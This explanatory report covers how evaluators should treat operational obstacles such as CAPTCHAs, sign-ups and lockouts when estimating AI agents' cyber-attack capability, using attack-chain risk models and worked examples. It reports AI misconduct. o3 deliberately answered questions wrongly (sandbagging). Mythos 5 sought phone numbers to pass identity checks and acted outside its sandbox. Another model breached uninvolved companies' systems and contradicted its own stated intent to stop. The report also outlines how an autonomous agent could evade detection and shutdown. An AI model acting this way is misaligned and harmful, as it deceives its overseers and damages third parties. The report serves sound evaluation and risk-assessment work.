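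*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should read logs as well as scores. In the studies it reviews, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks on some benchmarks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. The logs also show models choosing to fail, by refusing outright or by stopping work without explanation. OpenAI's o3 once reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

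Operational obstacles can account for a large share of failures. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks on live websites, attributes 8 of 26 sampled failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (31%) to anti-bot walls. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 52%. A failure can also have more than one cause. In one run, the agent used up its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA instead of doing the task. It couldn't pass the check, the test included no other way through, and it chose to keep trying.

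Evaluators don't agree about what a CAPTCHA failure means. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), some tests of web agents count CAPTCHAs as task failures and others don't report them at all. The paper recommends minimising their effect, partly because expecting agents to bypass CAPTCHAs is "ethically problematic". That concern makes sense for a shopping assistant, but a criminal won't share it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) classes CAPTCHAs as "environmental barriers", along with other infrastructure problems that stop an agent from finishing. Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs as a persistent weakness that limits what agents can do in the real world.

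Both classifications can be right, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues explain this with token budgets. If a test is meant to measure an agent's general ability to attack computer systems, a tight budget that cuts the agent off makes the score wrong. The score is correct if the test is meant to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, though it would be a mistake to generalise from it. Likewise, a sign-up form that stops the agent makes the score wrong for the first purpose but not for the second.

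### Real and spurious failures

The most detailed advice on sorting failures comes from METR (2024), the research non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, in its guidelines for capability elicitation. They divide failures into three types:

| Type | What it means | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works for nearly all tasks | The model refuses; a website blocks the agent as a bot; a session expires while the agent waits for a busy server | Correct the problem by hand and continue, fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
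| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a technical concept, or loses track of something it learned earlier | Try to improve the agent on practice tasks, but leave any failures in the final test |
| Tradeoff | A fix for this task might cause problems on others | The browsing tool can't display one particular website; the agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treat the failure as spurious, or improve the agent on practice tasks and leave what remains |

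METR's list of task bugs includes bot-blocking, under "unintentional difficulties for the agent that were not relevant to the human". A bot check that interrupts a test of exploit-writing fits that description, but if the attack itself needs an account, getting past the check is part of the attack. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) says it wants to detect systems that can do substantial harm without humans being the bottleneck, including by hiring or manipulating people. An evaluator testing for that danger can't treat every sign-up form as a bug.

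Failures caused by latency can fall into two of the categories. If a session expires because the model's servers are busy, the failure is spurious. But METR lists "issues related to wall-clock time" among the tradeoffs, which seems right when the long reasoning that makes an agent miss a login deadline also helps it with the exploit.

METR's advice on spurious failures leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in how to handle them, and the choice can change the score considerably. Suppose an agent fails at registration with three steps left, each with a 70% chance of success. If the evaluator supplies an account and lets the agent continue, the agent finishes about 34% of the time. If the evaluator counts the run as a success, the agent scores 100%. Supplying the account is clearly better when difficult work remains.

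The procedure also leans towards higher scores. Researchers are not allowed to use their discretion over spurious failures to lower a score, and they need specific evidence, such as a clear bug, to alter and rerun a task after a suspicious success. METR acknowledges in its *Autonomy evals guide* that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. METR describes the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tested whether the categories behave as expected. The guidelines are still useful because they make evaluators explain why a failure does or doesn't count.

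### Crediting the model past cheap obstacles

One view is that evaluators should ignore any obstacle an attacker could easily remove. METR's guidelines come closest to this. Under them, a score should represent what a model could do with plausible further improvement, even if the evaluators haven't made that improvement, because an ordinary user or someone who steals the model may make it later.

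The argument depends on the difference in harm between underrating a dangerous model and overrating a safe one. Suppose that underrating does 20 times as much damage. The evaluator should then credit the model with the attack whenever the chance that a real attacker could remove the obstacle is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the obstacle is needing a phone number, the chance is obviously higher than that.

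Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a more formal version. The developer replaces the people it doesn't trust with "bounding adversaries", stand-ins who are at least as dangerous, and measures what they can do with the model. If a stand-in owns a phone, they can complete the phone check themselves, so the test no longer measures whether the model can pass it.

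It is hard for evaluators to know when to stop removing obstacles. Each one can look easy to remove, but an attack may require removing many. If an attacker has a 90% chance of removing each of ten obstacles, independently, he removes all ten only 35% of the time. Evaluators may also remove obstacles that an attacker couldn't easily remove. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, and one of them, ExploitGym, switches off standard security protections. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but an attacker can't switch off a target's protections as easily as he can buy a phone number. If a developer evaluated its model as though every obstacle had been removed, it would end up restricting products because of attacks nobody could carry out.

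Defenders of the approach can reply that evaluators should check whether an attacker could remove an obstacle cheaply, not assume it. Evaluators can name what the attacker would have to buy and what it costs, and METR wants a third party to be able to review how they classified each failure. A false alarm also does less harm if it leads to more testing first. METR describes its protocol as a conservative early warning, and says the right response to a worrying score will often be to pause and build a better test. This reply works well for accounts and phone numbers, but not for an alert maintainer or a security team, because an attacker can't buy a way to remove them.

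### Counting the obstacle

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the best case for taking obstacles seriously. They point out that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. "Operational constraints" may make an attack impractical even if a model can do the technical part, in which case attackers will use that attack less often.

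Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, and ChatGPT made this widely available in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre did not detect a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw a sudden drop after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails probably wasn't the bottleneck. If so, an evaluator who measured only the quality of the emails would have expected many more attacks and told defenders to prepare for the wrong thing.

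This is only one example, and the paper mentions that slow adoption could also explain the result. The figures also can't show how much phishing there would have been without ChatGPT. Still, it is striking that losing a free resource visibly affected attacks when a big improvement in writing did not.

Inflated estimates can also misdirect research. Lukošiūtė and Swanda compare cyber benchmarks to the study of adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier. One early paper has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using the gradient-based methods it inspired to cause harm in a real product.

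An estimate that counts today's obstacles can go out of date quickly, though. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which said that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because agents couldn't reliably carry out long sequences. Agents failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Later that year, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range, although nobody was defending the network. A developer that had chosen its safeguards based on the earlier failures would have had little time to revise them.

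A more basic objection is that an obstacle that stops the agent may not stop an attacker who uses it. If an agent can't get an email account, we learn almost nothing about whether the attack would fail for a criminal who already has fifty accounts.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda could accept both points, since they don't propose taking an agent's failures at face value. They want to know which attackers would adopt the tool, whether it would save them money, and whether they could use it on many targets at once. An obstacle that costs an attacker a dollar to overcome would have little effect on that analysis. Counting an obstacle properly therefore means estimating what an attacker would spend to overcome it, which may be very little even if the agent failed at it in the test.

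### Reporting both figures for a named attacker

If the answer depends on the attacker, the evaluator can specify one and report the model's success rate with and without the help that attacker could supply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda come close to this by asking for attacker profiles and economic measures. Using Redwood Research's stand-in adversaries also requires the developer to say who the attacker is, and the International AI Safety Report separates what AI can assist with from what it can execute alone.

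Reporting both estimates is useful because they inform different decisions, and a single number between them would be wrong for both. A developer deciding how closely to monitor its customers should care about the assisted estimate, because its customers have phones and bank accounts. The unaided estimate matters more if the developer is worried about an agent escaping its control.

But a safety policy usually requires a single answer on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and reporting two numbers lets people quote whichever they prefer. Readers may also lose the distinction, as in some retellings of the GPT-4 CAPTCHA test. A developer that wanted a low score could also abuse the choice of attacker by specifying one with no money or accomplices.

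A policy can deal with the first problem by stating in advance which figure triggers which safeguard. The second is harder, because naming the attacker before the test stops a developer from choosing one to suit the result but not from choosing a weak one at the start. Someone outside the company should probably have a say in the choice. Still, reporting both figures seems better than reporting only one. Readers who want a cautious estimate can use the assisted figure, and comparing the two shows how much the obstacles matter. Reporting both does require the evaluator to decide which obstacles the named attacker could remove.

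### Deciding whether an obstacle should count

Evaluators can start by comparing the price of removing an obstacle with what the attack costs and what the attacker expects to gain. A CAPTCHA-solving fee that is trivial for one serious attack can still deter a spammer who needs thousands of accounts.

It also matters whether the attacker pays once or for every attack. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between computing power spent on improving an agent before an attack, which can help with many later attacks, and computing power spent during one. Suppose a better browsing tool costs $5,000 to build, and the alternative is to pay a person $1 per attack to handle the websites. The tool isn't worth building for one attack, but over 10,000 attacks it costs only 50 cents per attack. A high one-off cost may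 therefore keep out amateurs but hardly affect an organised group, particularly one that shares or sells what it builds.

#### Whether the help takes skill

If a model fails without help that anybody could supply, the failure is weak evidence that it cannot carry out the attack. Two studies by RAND, a research organisation, show how much difference such help can make. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half of them use 2025 chatbots. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

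RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the only other help was minimal oversight "to work around hung processes" (programs that had stopped responding).

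A strict test of unaided ability might have failed the agent whenever a process hung. Those failures would have been clearly misleading, because a person with no knowledge of hacking can notice that nothing is happening, and a simple time limit in the scaffold could catch the same problem.

The study is weaker evidence about novices than its title suggests, because no novices took part. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and they presumably knew what a run looked like when it was working properly. The study also used newer models than the earlier one, ran them as agents rather than as chatbots, and replaced the participants with RAND's staff. Repeating the test with real beginners would be worthwhile.

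Other evidence suggests that the person using the AI can matter a lot. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that whether handing a task over to AI helped "depends strongly on expertise". Experts wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks. SC Media describes a test in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a vulnerability, and a human analyst got full access in about five minutes. If an agent needs guidance from that analyst, its failure is much closer to a real inability to carry out the attack, because an attacker who could provide that guidance hardly needs the agent.

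#### Whether a better model or scaffold removes it

An obstacle that disappears when the agent gets slightly faster or has better supporting software shouldn't count for much, because speed and software are both likely to improve soon. Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 58% of 36 test tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students on the first attempt. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, they raised the score by more than 40%, to at least 81%.

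Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt worked best. Retraining it also helped, even though only 33 successful runs were available.

Much of the gain may come simply from trying again, because the 58% is for a single attempt and the best results allowed several. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise 58% to 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reaching 82% would take more attempts than that. The experiment shows that an untuned agent's score can be far below what a cheap effort would achieve. But its tasks were technical puzzles, so it doesn't show that $36 would get an agent past an operational obstacle such as a sign-up form.

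More computing power may not help with every obstacle, even though UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in its benefits on two cyber ranges. An agent that keeps trying can eventually find an email provider with fewer requirements, as Mythos 5 did, but more attempts won't get it a phone number if every provider requires one.

#### Whether failed attempts have consequences

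Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments that keep a record of what an attacker has done and environments that don't. An attacker studying a program on his own computer can start again as often as he likes, but he can't if a login page locks the account after several failures. In their analysis, the attacker gets many attempts in environments like his own computer and one attempt in environments like the login page, so he has to practise for the login page somewhere else beforehand.

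Most operational obstacles fall between these extremes, because a failure may or may not get the attacker blocked. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the attack with probability d. If these probabilities stay the same throughout, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If an agent with an unlimited budget succeeds on 5% of its attempts, its chance of eventually succeeding is 100% when failures have no consequences. That chance falls to 34% if one failure in ten ends the attack, and to 10% if half of them do, though the agent's skill is the same in all three cases. A test that allows unlimited retries will therefore overstate the agent's chances against a site that blocks attackers after failed attempts, and a test that allows only one attempt will understate its chances against a site that doesn't.

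These considerations apply differently to two obstacles that Mythos 5 met. Registering on PyPI costs a criminal little, takes no skill, and apparently allowed hundreds of failed attempts without any response, so an agent's failure there is nearly irrelevant to an assisted estimate. The GitHub maintainer's refusal of its code should count even for a well-equipped attacker, because an attacker faces a new maintainer with each project and risks a public warning after each failure. Both obstacles should count for an agent working alone.

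### When an obstacle changes what the model chooses

An obstacle can also give a model information about where it is. Mythos 5 briefly took PyPI's bot protection as a sign that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later replayed the run to that point and questioned the model. The model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. It added that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

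If the model had met such a check and chosen to stop, as it had said it would, an evaluator looking only at the score would have recorded a failure to pass the check. A criminal might be able to reverse that choice by persuading the model that the check was part of an exercise.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would have kept its word. It searched at length for a phone number to get past what is at least a mild identity check. Anthropic also tried making the environment look more real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, whichever evidence it saw. Signs of reality affected Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions until Anthropic told it unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

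Another model's statements about whether it would stop were no more reliable. Anthropic asked the internal research model from one of its other incidents whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to a model's statement that it would stop at an obstacle unless they have seen it stop. Models differ, however, and Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

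An obstacle can even make an agent more dangerous. When the internal research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours, the model looked for it elsewhere and broke into systems belonging to uninvolved companies. Anthropic replayed the run with one change to the instructions, which let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that option, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

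Whether a model's choice to stop should lower the estimate depends on the attacker. METR treats refusals as spurious because a small amount of retraining is likely to remove them. This is right for an attacker who has stolen the model or downloaded an open one. A customer of a commercial service can't retrain it so easily, and in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access met refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests. If an agent is acting without an operator, there may be nobody to persuade it to continue, so the evaluator also needs to measure its willingness.

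Evaluators could test separately whether a model is able to pass an obstacle and whether it chooses not to. To test choice, they could use a registration page that looks real but accepts any answer, and see whether the appearance of a check makes the model stop. To test ability, they could use a page that is as hard as a real one but clearly labelled as part of an authorised exercise, so that the model has no reason to hold back.

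## How can obstacles be built into an estimate of attack risk?

After deciding which obstacles should count, an evaluator has to combine them with the agent's technical ability. Evaluators usually do this with an attack chain, a model that splits an attack into stages and gives each a cost or a chance of success.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the general formula:

Risk = N × P × H

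N is the number of attacks per year, P is the chance that an attack gets through every stage, and H is the expected harm from a successful attack. If an attack needs every stage to work, P is exactly the product of the chances of success at each stage, provided each chance assumes success at all the earlier stages. The chance for a registration stage is therefore how often an agent registers once it has an email address, not how often agents register in general.

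Because the stages' chances of success multiply, an attack is no more likely to succeed than its hardest stage. If an agent can register only 10% of the time, even a perfect exploit can't raise P above 10%. The paper applies this reasoning to biological attacks, where AI help with the informational stages may make little difference while the physical stages remain hard.

Cyberattacks often have more than one route, and the limit applies only to routes that include the hard stage. Suppose an agent has an 8% chance of success through a route that requires an account and a 20% chance through one that doesn't. If it can try both and their outcomes are independent, its overall chance is 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 found a route that didn't require an account when it came across a poorly protected web application, so a model that included a registration stage would have been wrong for that attack.

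### Finding the bottleneck

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, focus mainly on what attacks cost. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take experts months, which limits attacks that rely on one to well-funded groups.

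The first step in the framework, developed at Google DeepMind, is to choose typical attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches, and settled on seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). The 12,000 attempts show what attackers wanted help with, but not what worked.

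Next, they divided the attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and looked for bottlenecks, the phases that pose significant hurdles for attackers. To find them, they used the breach records and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks. They then chose 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The last step is to estimate how much a model reduces the cost of each phase, based on how quickly and reliably it works, how much expertise its user needs, and how many targets it can handle.

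A bottleneck can move when AI makes one phase of an attack cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000: $8,000 for the exploit, $1,500 for other technical work, and $500 for accounts and phone numbers. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit by 95%, to $400, the whole attack costs $2,400. The accounts and phone numbers still cost $500, but their share of the total has risen from 5% to 21%, and they now cost more than the exploit. An evaluator who did the analysis before the model improved would have had little reason to look at these items.

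Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. That score is now only of historical interest. The model did best on "operational security" challenges, solving 40% of them, but these tested whether it could avoid detection and attribution, not whether it could get an account.

The framework could easily include account registration as a phase with its own cost, but the challenges didn't test registration. Each challenge allowed 30 interactions of one shell command each, while Mythos 5 took about 1,326 actions to get from its plan to the point of publishing a package. The records of misuse did include some operational work, such as generating fake company profiles and automating logins to compromised accounts, so attackers were already asking AI for help with tasks that capture-the-flag scores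 barely measure.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

A cost analysis shows which parts of an attack are getting easier, but not how much damage to expect. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to link obstacles to attack risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their nine models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods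 into 14 "tactics".

The first task is to estimate the risk of attacks made without significant help from AI, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a check on the review process. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

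The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. Experts see a task that a model can solve and estimate how well attackers would do with such a model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a survey of these methods, quotes an earlier study that asked for attackers' "probability of successfully achieving the risk model step". Murray and colleagues took their tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. They then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible annual losses.

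#### Steps that no benchmark covers

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into helping with an attack. Murray and colleagues use one of them anyway and ask the estimators to extrapolate. They acknowledge this limitation, which seems serious because skill at cryptography puzzles is weak evidence of skill at deceiving people.

They don't ask for new estimates for steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This is sensible when a human attacker uses AI, since AI could raise the chance by at most 15 percentage points. It would be a mistake for an agent working alone, because a step that people nearly always complete, such as filling in a sign-up form, may stop the agent.

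Some of the models treat Resource Development, the tactic that covers acquiring accounts, infrastructure and tools, as certain to succeed. An attacker who fails at this stage never launches the attack, so the reasoning is that failure should reduce the number of attempts rather than the chance of success. Both ways of counting give the same risk if the modeller is consistent. Suppose 100 agents try to get an account, 30 succeed, and 27% of those complete the attack. The modeller can count 100 attempts with an 8.1% chance of success or 30 attempts with a 27% chance, and both give about eight successful attacks. But a reader who took 27% as the agent's unaided chance of success would overestimate that chance more than threefold.

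Moving an obstacle into the number of attempts also makes it harder to estimate, because the estimates of quantities were less reliable than those of probabilities. Nine human experts provided estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities.

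In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased expected losses. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest reason for the change. The simulated experts attributed this partly to attackers' lack of infrastructure and the risk of attracting law enforcement. That would fit the idea that operational obstacles limit the scale of attacks more than their quality, but the explanation comes from a language model, not from observing attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

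The risk models also leave out new defences that organisations might adopt in response to AI, and they assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get that access if safeguards improve.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain events depend on one another, to help set risk thresholds. A network could link two obstacles to a common cause. For example, a slow model might miss both a login deadline and a registration deadline. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but in theirs each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score, so the networks reflect slowness only if the estimators allowed for it.

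### A worked example

Suppose an agent is trying to publish a malicious software package, and has a 60% chance of producing one that works. It then needs to get an email account (30%), register with the package site (50%), and get the package past an automated scan (90%). These probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

With one try at each stage, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 8%. The table shows how that chance changes if the agent gets help or can retry the email and registration stages. It still gets only one try at producing the package and one at passing the scan.

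| Conditions | Gets an email account | Registers | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each | 30% | 50% | 8% |
| A helper supplies both | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Ten free, independent tries at each | 97% | 99.9% | 52% |
| Lockout after three tries at each | 66% | 88% | 31% |

The 8% estimate assumes that any failure is final. This may be realistic for a site that bans a user after one failed attempt, but it is too pessimistic for most email providers, since an agent can try another one.

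The 54% estimate assumes that the helper always succeeds and that the accounts he supplies work as well as ones the agent registered itself. If the package site blocked half of the supplied accounts as suspicious, the chance of success would fall to 27%.

Ten free tries help the agent almost as much as the helper does. The 97% figure (1 − 0.7^10) assumes the tries are independent, cost nothing and attract no attention. If 30% of agent set-ups can always get an account and the rest never can, ten tries are no better than one. If each set-up also either always or never succeeds at registration, independently of the email step, the chance of completing the attack stays at 8%. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by letting the same set-up try several times.

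The lockout estimate of 31% assumes that the agent can't return after being locked out. If it could start again under a new identity twice at each stage, it would have nine tries instead of three, and its chance of success would return to 52%. The effectiveness of a lockout therefore depends on how well the site can recognise a returning attacker.

The rule about retries also determines which stage is the bottleneck. With one try at each stage, an agent that could always get email accounts would see its chance of success rise from 8% to 27%, while one that could always produce the package would see it rise only to 13.5%. With ten tries, the email improvement would raise the chance from 52% to only 54%, while the package improvement would raise it to 87%. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every pass rate and still disagree about which stage limits the agent more.

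### Costs paid once and costs paid for every target

A cost that recurs with every target can make up most of the spending in a large campaign. If an attacker spends $2,000 developing a reusable attack and then needs a new $3 account for each target, the accounts will have cost more than the development by the 667th target.

| Targets | Development cost | Account cost | Total | Accounts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
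| 1 | $2,000 | $3 | $2,003 | 0.1% |
| 100 | $2,000 | $300 | $2,300 | 13% |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 | 94% |

If 1% of attacks succeed and each success is worth $500, the attacker earns an average of $5 per target, so even the largest campaign is profitable if the account needed for each target costs less than that. If the price of an account rises to $6, the attacker loses an average of $1 per target, and adding targets increases the loss. The same price increase would barely affect someone attacking a single company for $50,000.

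*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even low success rates can be economically viable because AI agents can attempt attacks on a massive scale. Whether this holds depends on what each attempt uses up. If an attempt costs 5 cents in computing and succeeds 1% of the time, each success costs $5. If every attempt also uses up a $3 account, each success costs $305. The argument is therefore strong for scanning thousands of public websites but weaker where the attacker loses an account with each failed attempt.

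An attacker may also need a helper's time for every target. A helper who spends five minutes per attack on the email and registration stages can support 480 attacks in a 40-hour week. At a 54% success rate, about 259 succeed. An unaided agent with an 8.1% success rate would need about 3,200 attempts to match that, which may be feasible if many copies run and each gets only one try at each stage. A large-scale attacker might therefore prefer to let the agent work alone. Multiplying the 54% assisted success rate by the number of attacks an unattended agent could launch would be a mistake, because the helper couldn't support that many.

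Whether an obstacle recurs depends on the attack. A package published from a single registry account can be installed on many systems, so Mythos 5 didn't have to register again for each system that installed its package.

Murray and colleagues similarly distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of targets, from an attack on one of them. In their model of criminals who steal and sell login details, they treat preparation as part of the campaign and set the chance that preparation succeeds to 100%, so the other probabilities apply to individual attacks. This works if the attacker prepares once for the whole campaign. If the attacker needs a new account for every target, the modeller has to include the chance of getting one in the estimate for each attack.

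### Ways to get the estimate wrong

Evaluators can mistakenly count an obstacle twice. Suppose the 60% success rate in the worked example came from a test in which the agent already had to get an email account. Multiplying by the 30% email rate again would give an estimate of 8% instead of the correct 27%. To avoid this error, Murray and colleagues sometimes set the chance of evading defences to 100%, because the chances of success at other steps already reflect it.

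The opposite error is to leave the obstacle out. If a modeller assumes that preparation always succeeds and forgets to reduce the number of attempts, the estimate implies that everyone who wants an account gets one.

Evaluators can also go wrong by treating linked failures as independent. They can't safely multiply the email and registration rates if they measured each one separately across all agents. Slow agents might fail at both steps, so that every agent that gets an email account also registers. The chance of passing both would then be 30% instead of 15%, and the chance of completing the attack would be 16% instead of 8%. The true figure could also be below 8% if long reasoning helps an agent solve a puzzle at one stage but makes it miss a deadline at the next.

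Failures can also be linked across targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe that conventional worms and botnets repeat the same actions on every machine, so a single patch or shared signature can stop them all. They expect agents that adapt at each step to avoid this weakness. Suppose 1,000 attacks each have a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is ten whether or not the attacks are linked, but the chance of at least one success is 1% if they all succeed or fail together and over 99.99% if they are independent. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, since copies of the same model often behave alike.

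This kind of link doesn't affect an estimate of average annual losses, but it does affect an estimate of the chance of a very bad year. A thousand attacks that succeed together would do far more damage at once than ten scattered successes. Murray and colleagues note that their method captures such extreme outcomes poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount.

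Old pass rates can cause even larger errors. If the registration stage in the worked example used Roundtable's 2025 ceiling of 2% on reCAPTCHA's 4×4 grids instead of Claude Sonnet 5's 50.5% in 2026, the final estimate would be 25 times lower. The later test was easier, but an evaluator who reused the old figure would still probably underestimate a current agent. An old figure can also be too high if the site has since redesigned its checks.

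Linking probabilities to benchmark scores, as Murray and colleagues do, makes it easier to update a risk model when AI improves, but it can't account for changes the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, a better browsing tool could double an agent's registration rate without changing its Cybench score. Also, once an agent solves every task in a benchmark, its score can't rise, however much the agent improves.

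### Agents that have to support themselves

Operational obstacles matter most for an agent working without human help. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent would be an AI system able to run sophisticated attacks for weeks or months without human oversight. It would need offensive capabilities, such as finding flaws and moving through a well-defended network. To keep running, it would also need operational capabilities, such as maintaining its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, getting money and computing power, avoiding detection and shutdown, and adapting as defenders respond.

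Running the model is likely to be the most expensive part of the infrastructure, and possibly the hardest to arrange. The first such agent might need tens to hundreds of high-end AI processors. Buying and installing them would take a lot of money and probably human help, and a cloud provider could cut off an agent that rented them. An agent would also have to pass cloud providers' identity checks, which agents tested in 2025 failed, although they could navigate the providers' systems.

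The model's size is another obstacle. The files for a large open model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for typical malware, so defenders would be more likely to notice an agent trying to run a full copy of itself inside a victim's network. The agent could instead leave a small program there and do its reasoning elsewhere, but it would then depend on the connection between the two.

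These obstacles could shrink quickly. The computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has been falling by a factor of two to three each year. If that continued for three years, an agent that needs 100 processors today would need between 4 and 13.

An agent with a human operator may face none of these problems, because the operator can pay for the computing power and pass the identity checks. But each intervention may give investigators something to trace, so even a well-resourced attacker might prefer an agent that needs less help.

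An ordinary attack chain can also understate how hard it is for an agent to support itself over a long period. In the worked example, the agent has to get an email account only once, but an independent agent has to keep paying for computing power and replacing accounts that providers close. If it has a 90% chance of meeting all its needs in any given month, and the months are independent, it has a 73% chance of lasting three months but only a 28% chance of lasting a year. An evaluator therefore has to specify how long the agent must survive.

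## What should a capability report say about obstacles?

An agent can have a 54% chance of completing an attack if a helper supplies its accounts, but only 8% if not. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't interpret it without knowing whether the agent had that help. Developers and testing institutes usually state whether they turned off the model's safeguards, and often whether a person helped, but they report much less about accounts, phone numbers and deadlines.

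### What recent reports disclose

The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. In one test, OpenAI asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The model had the browser's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised it for safety, but OpenAI barred them from giving it "any expert knowledge or ideas". The model produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

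This is good reporting because it shows what an attacker would have to supply and that the attack on the real product took 41 hours rather than 29. It also shows that a person helped slightly, by noticing that the first target was too easy. A criminal would learn this as soon as the exploit failed on a real browser, but an agent working alone might have reported success and stopped.

OpenAI also states the conditions of its automated tests. On ExploitGym, it capped tokens but not clock time, and it kept the environment offline. Irregular tested the model separately in sandboxes that also lacked public internet access, so a real sign-up form couldn't have affected either result.

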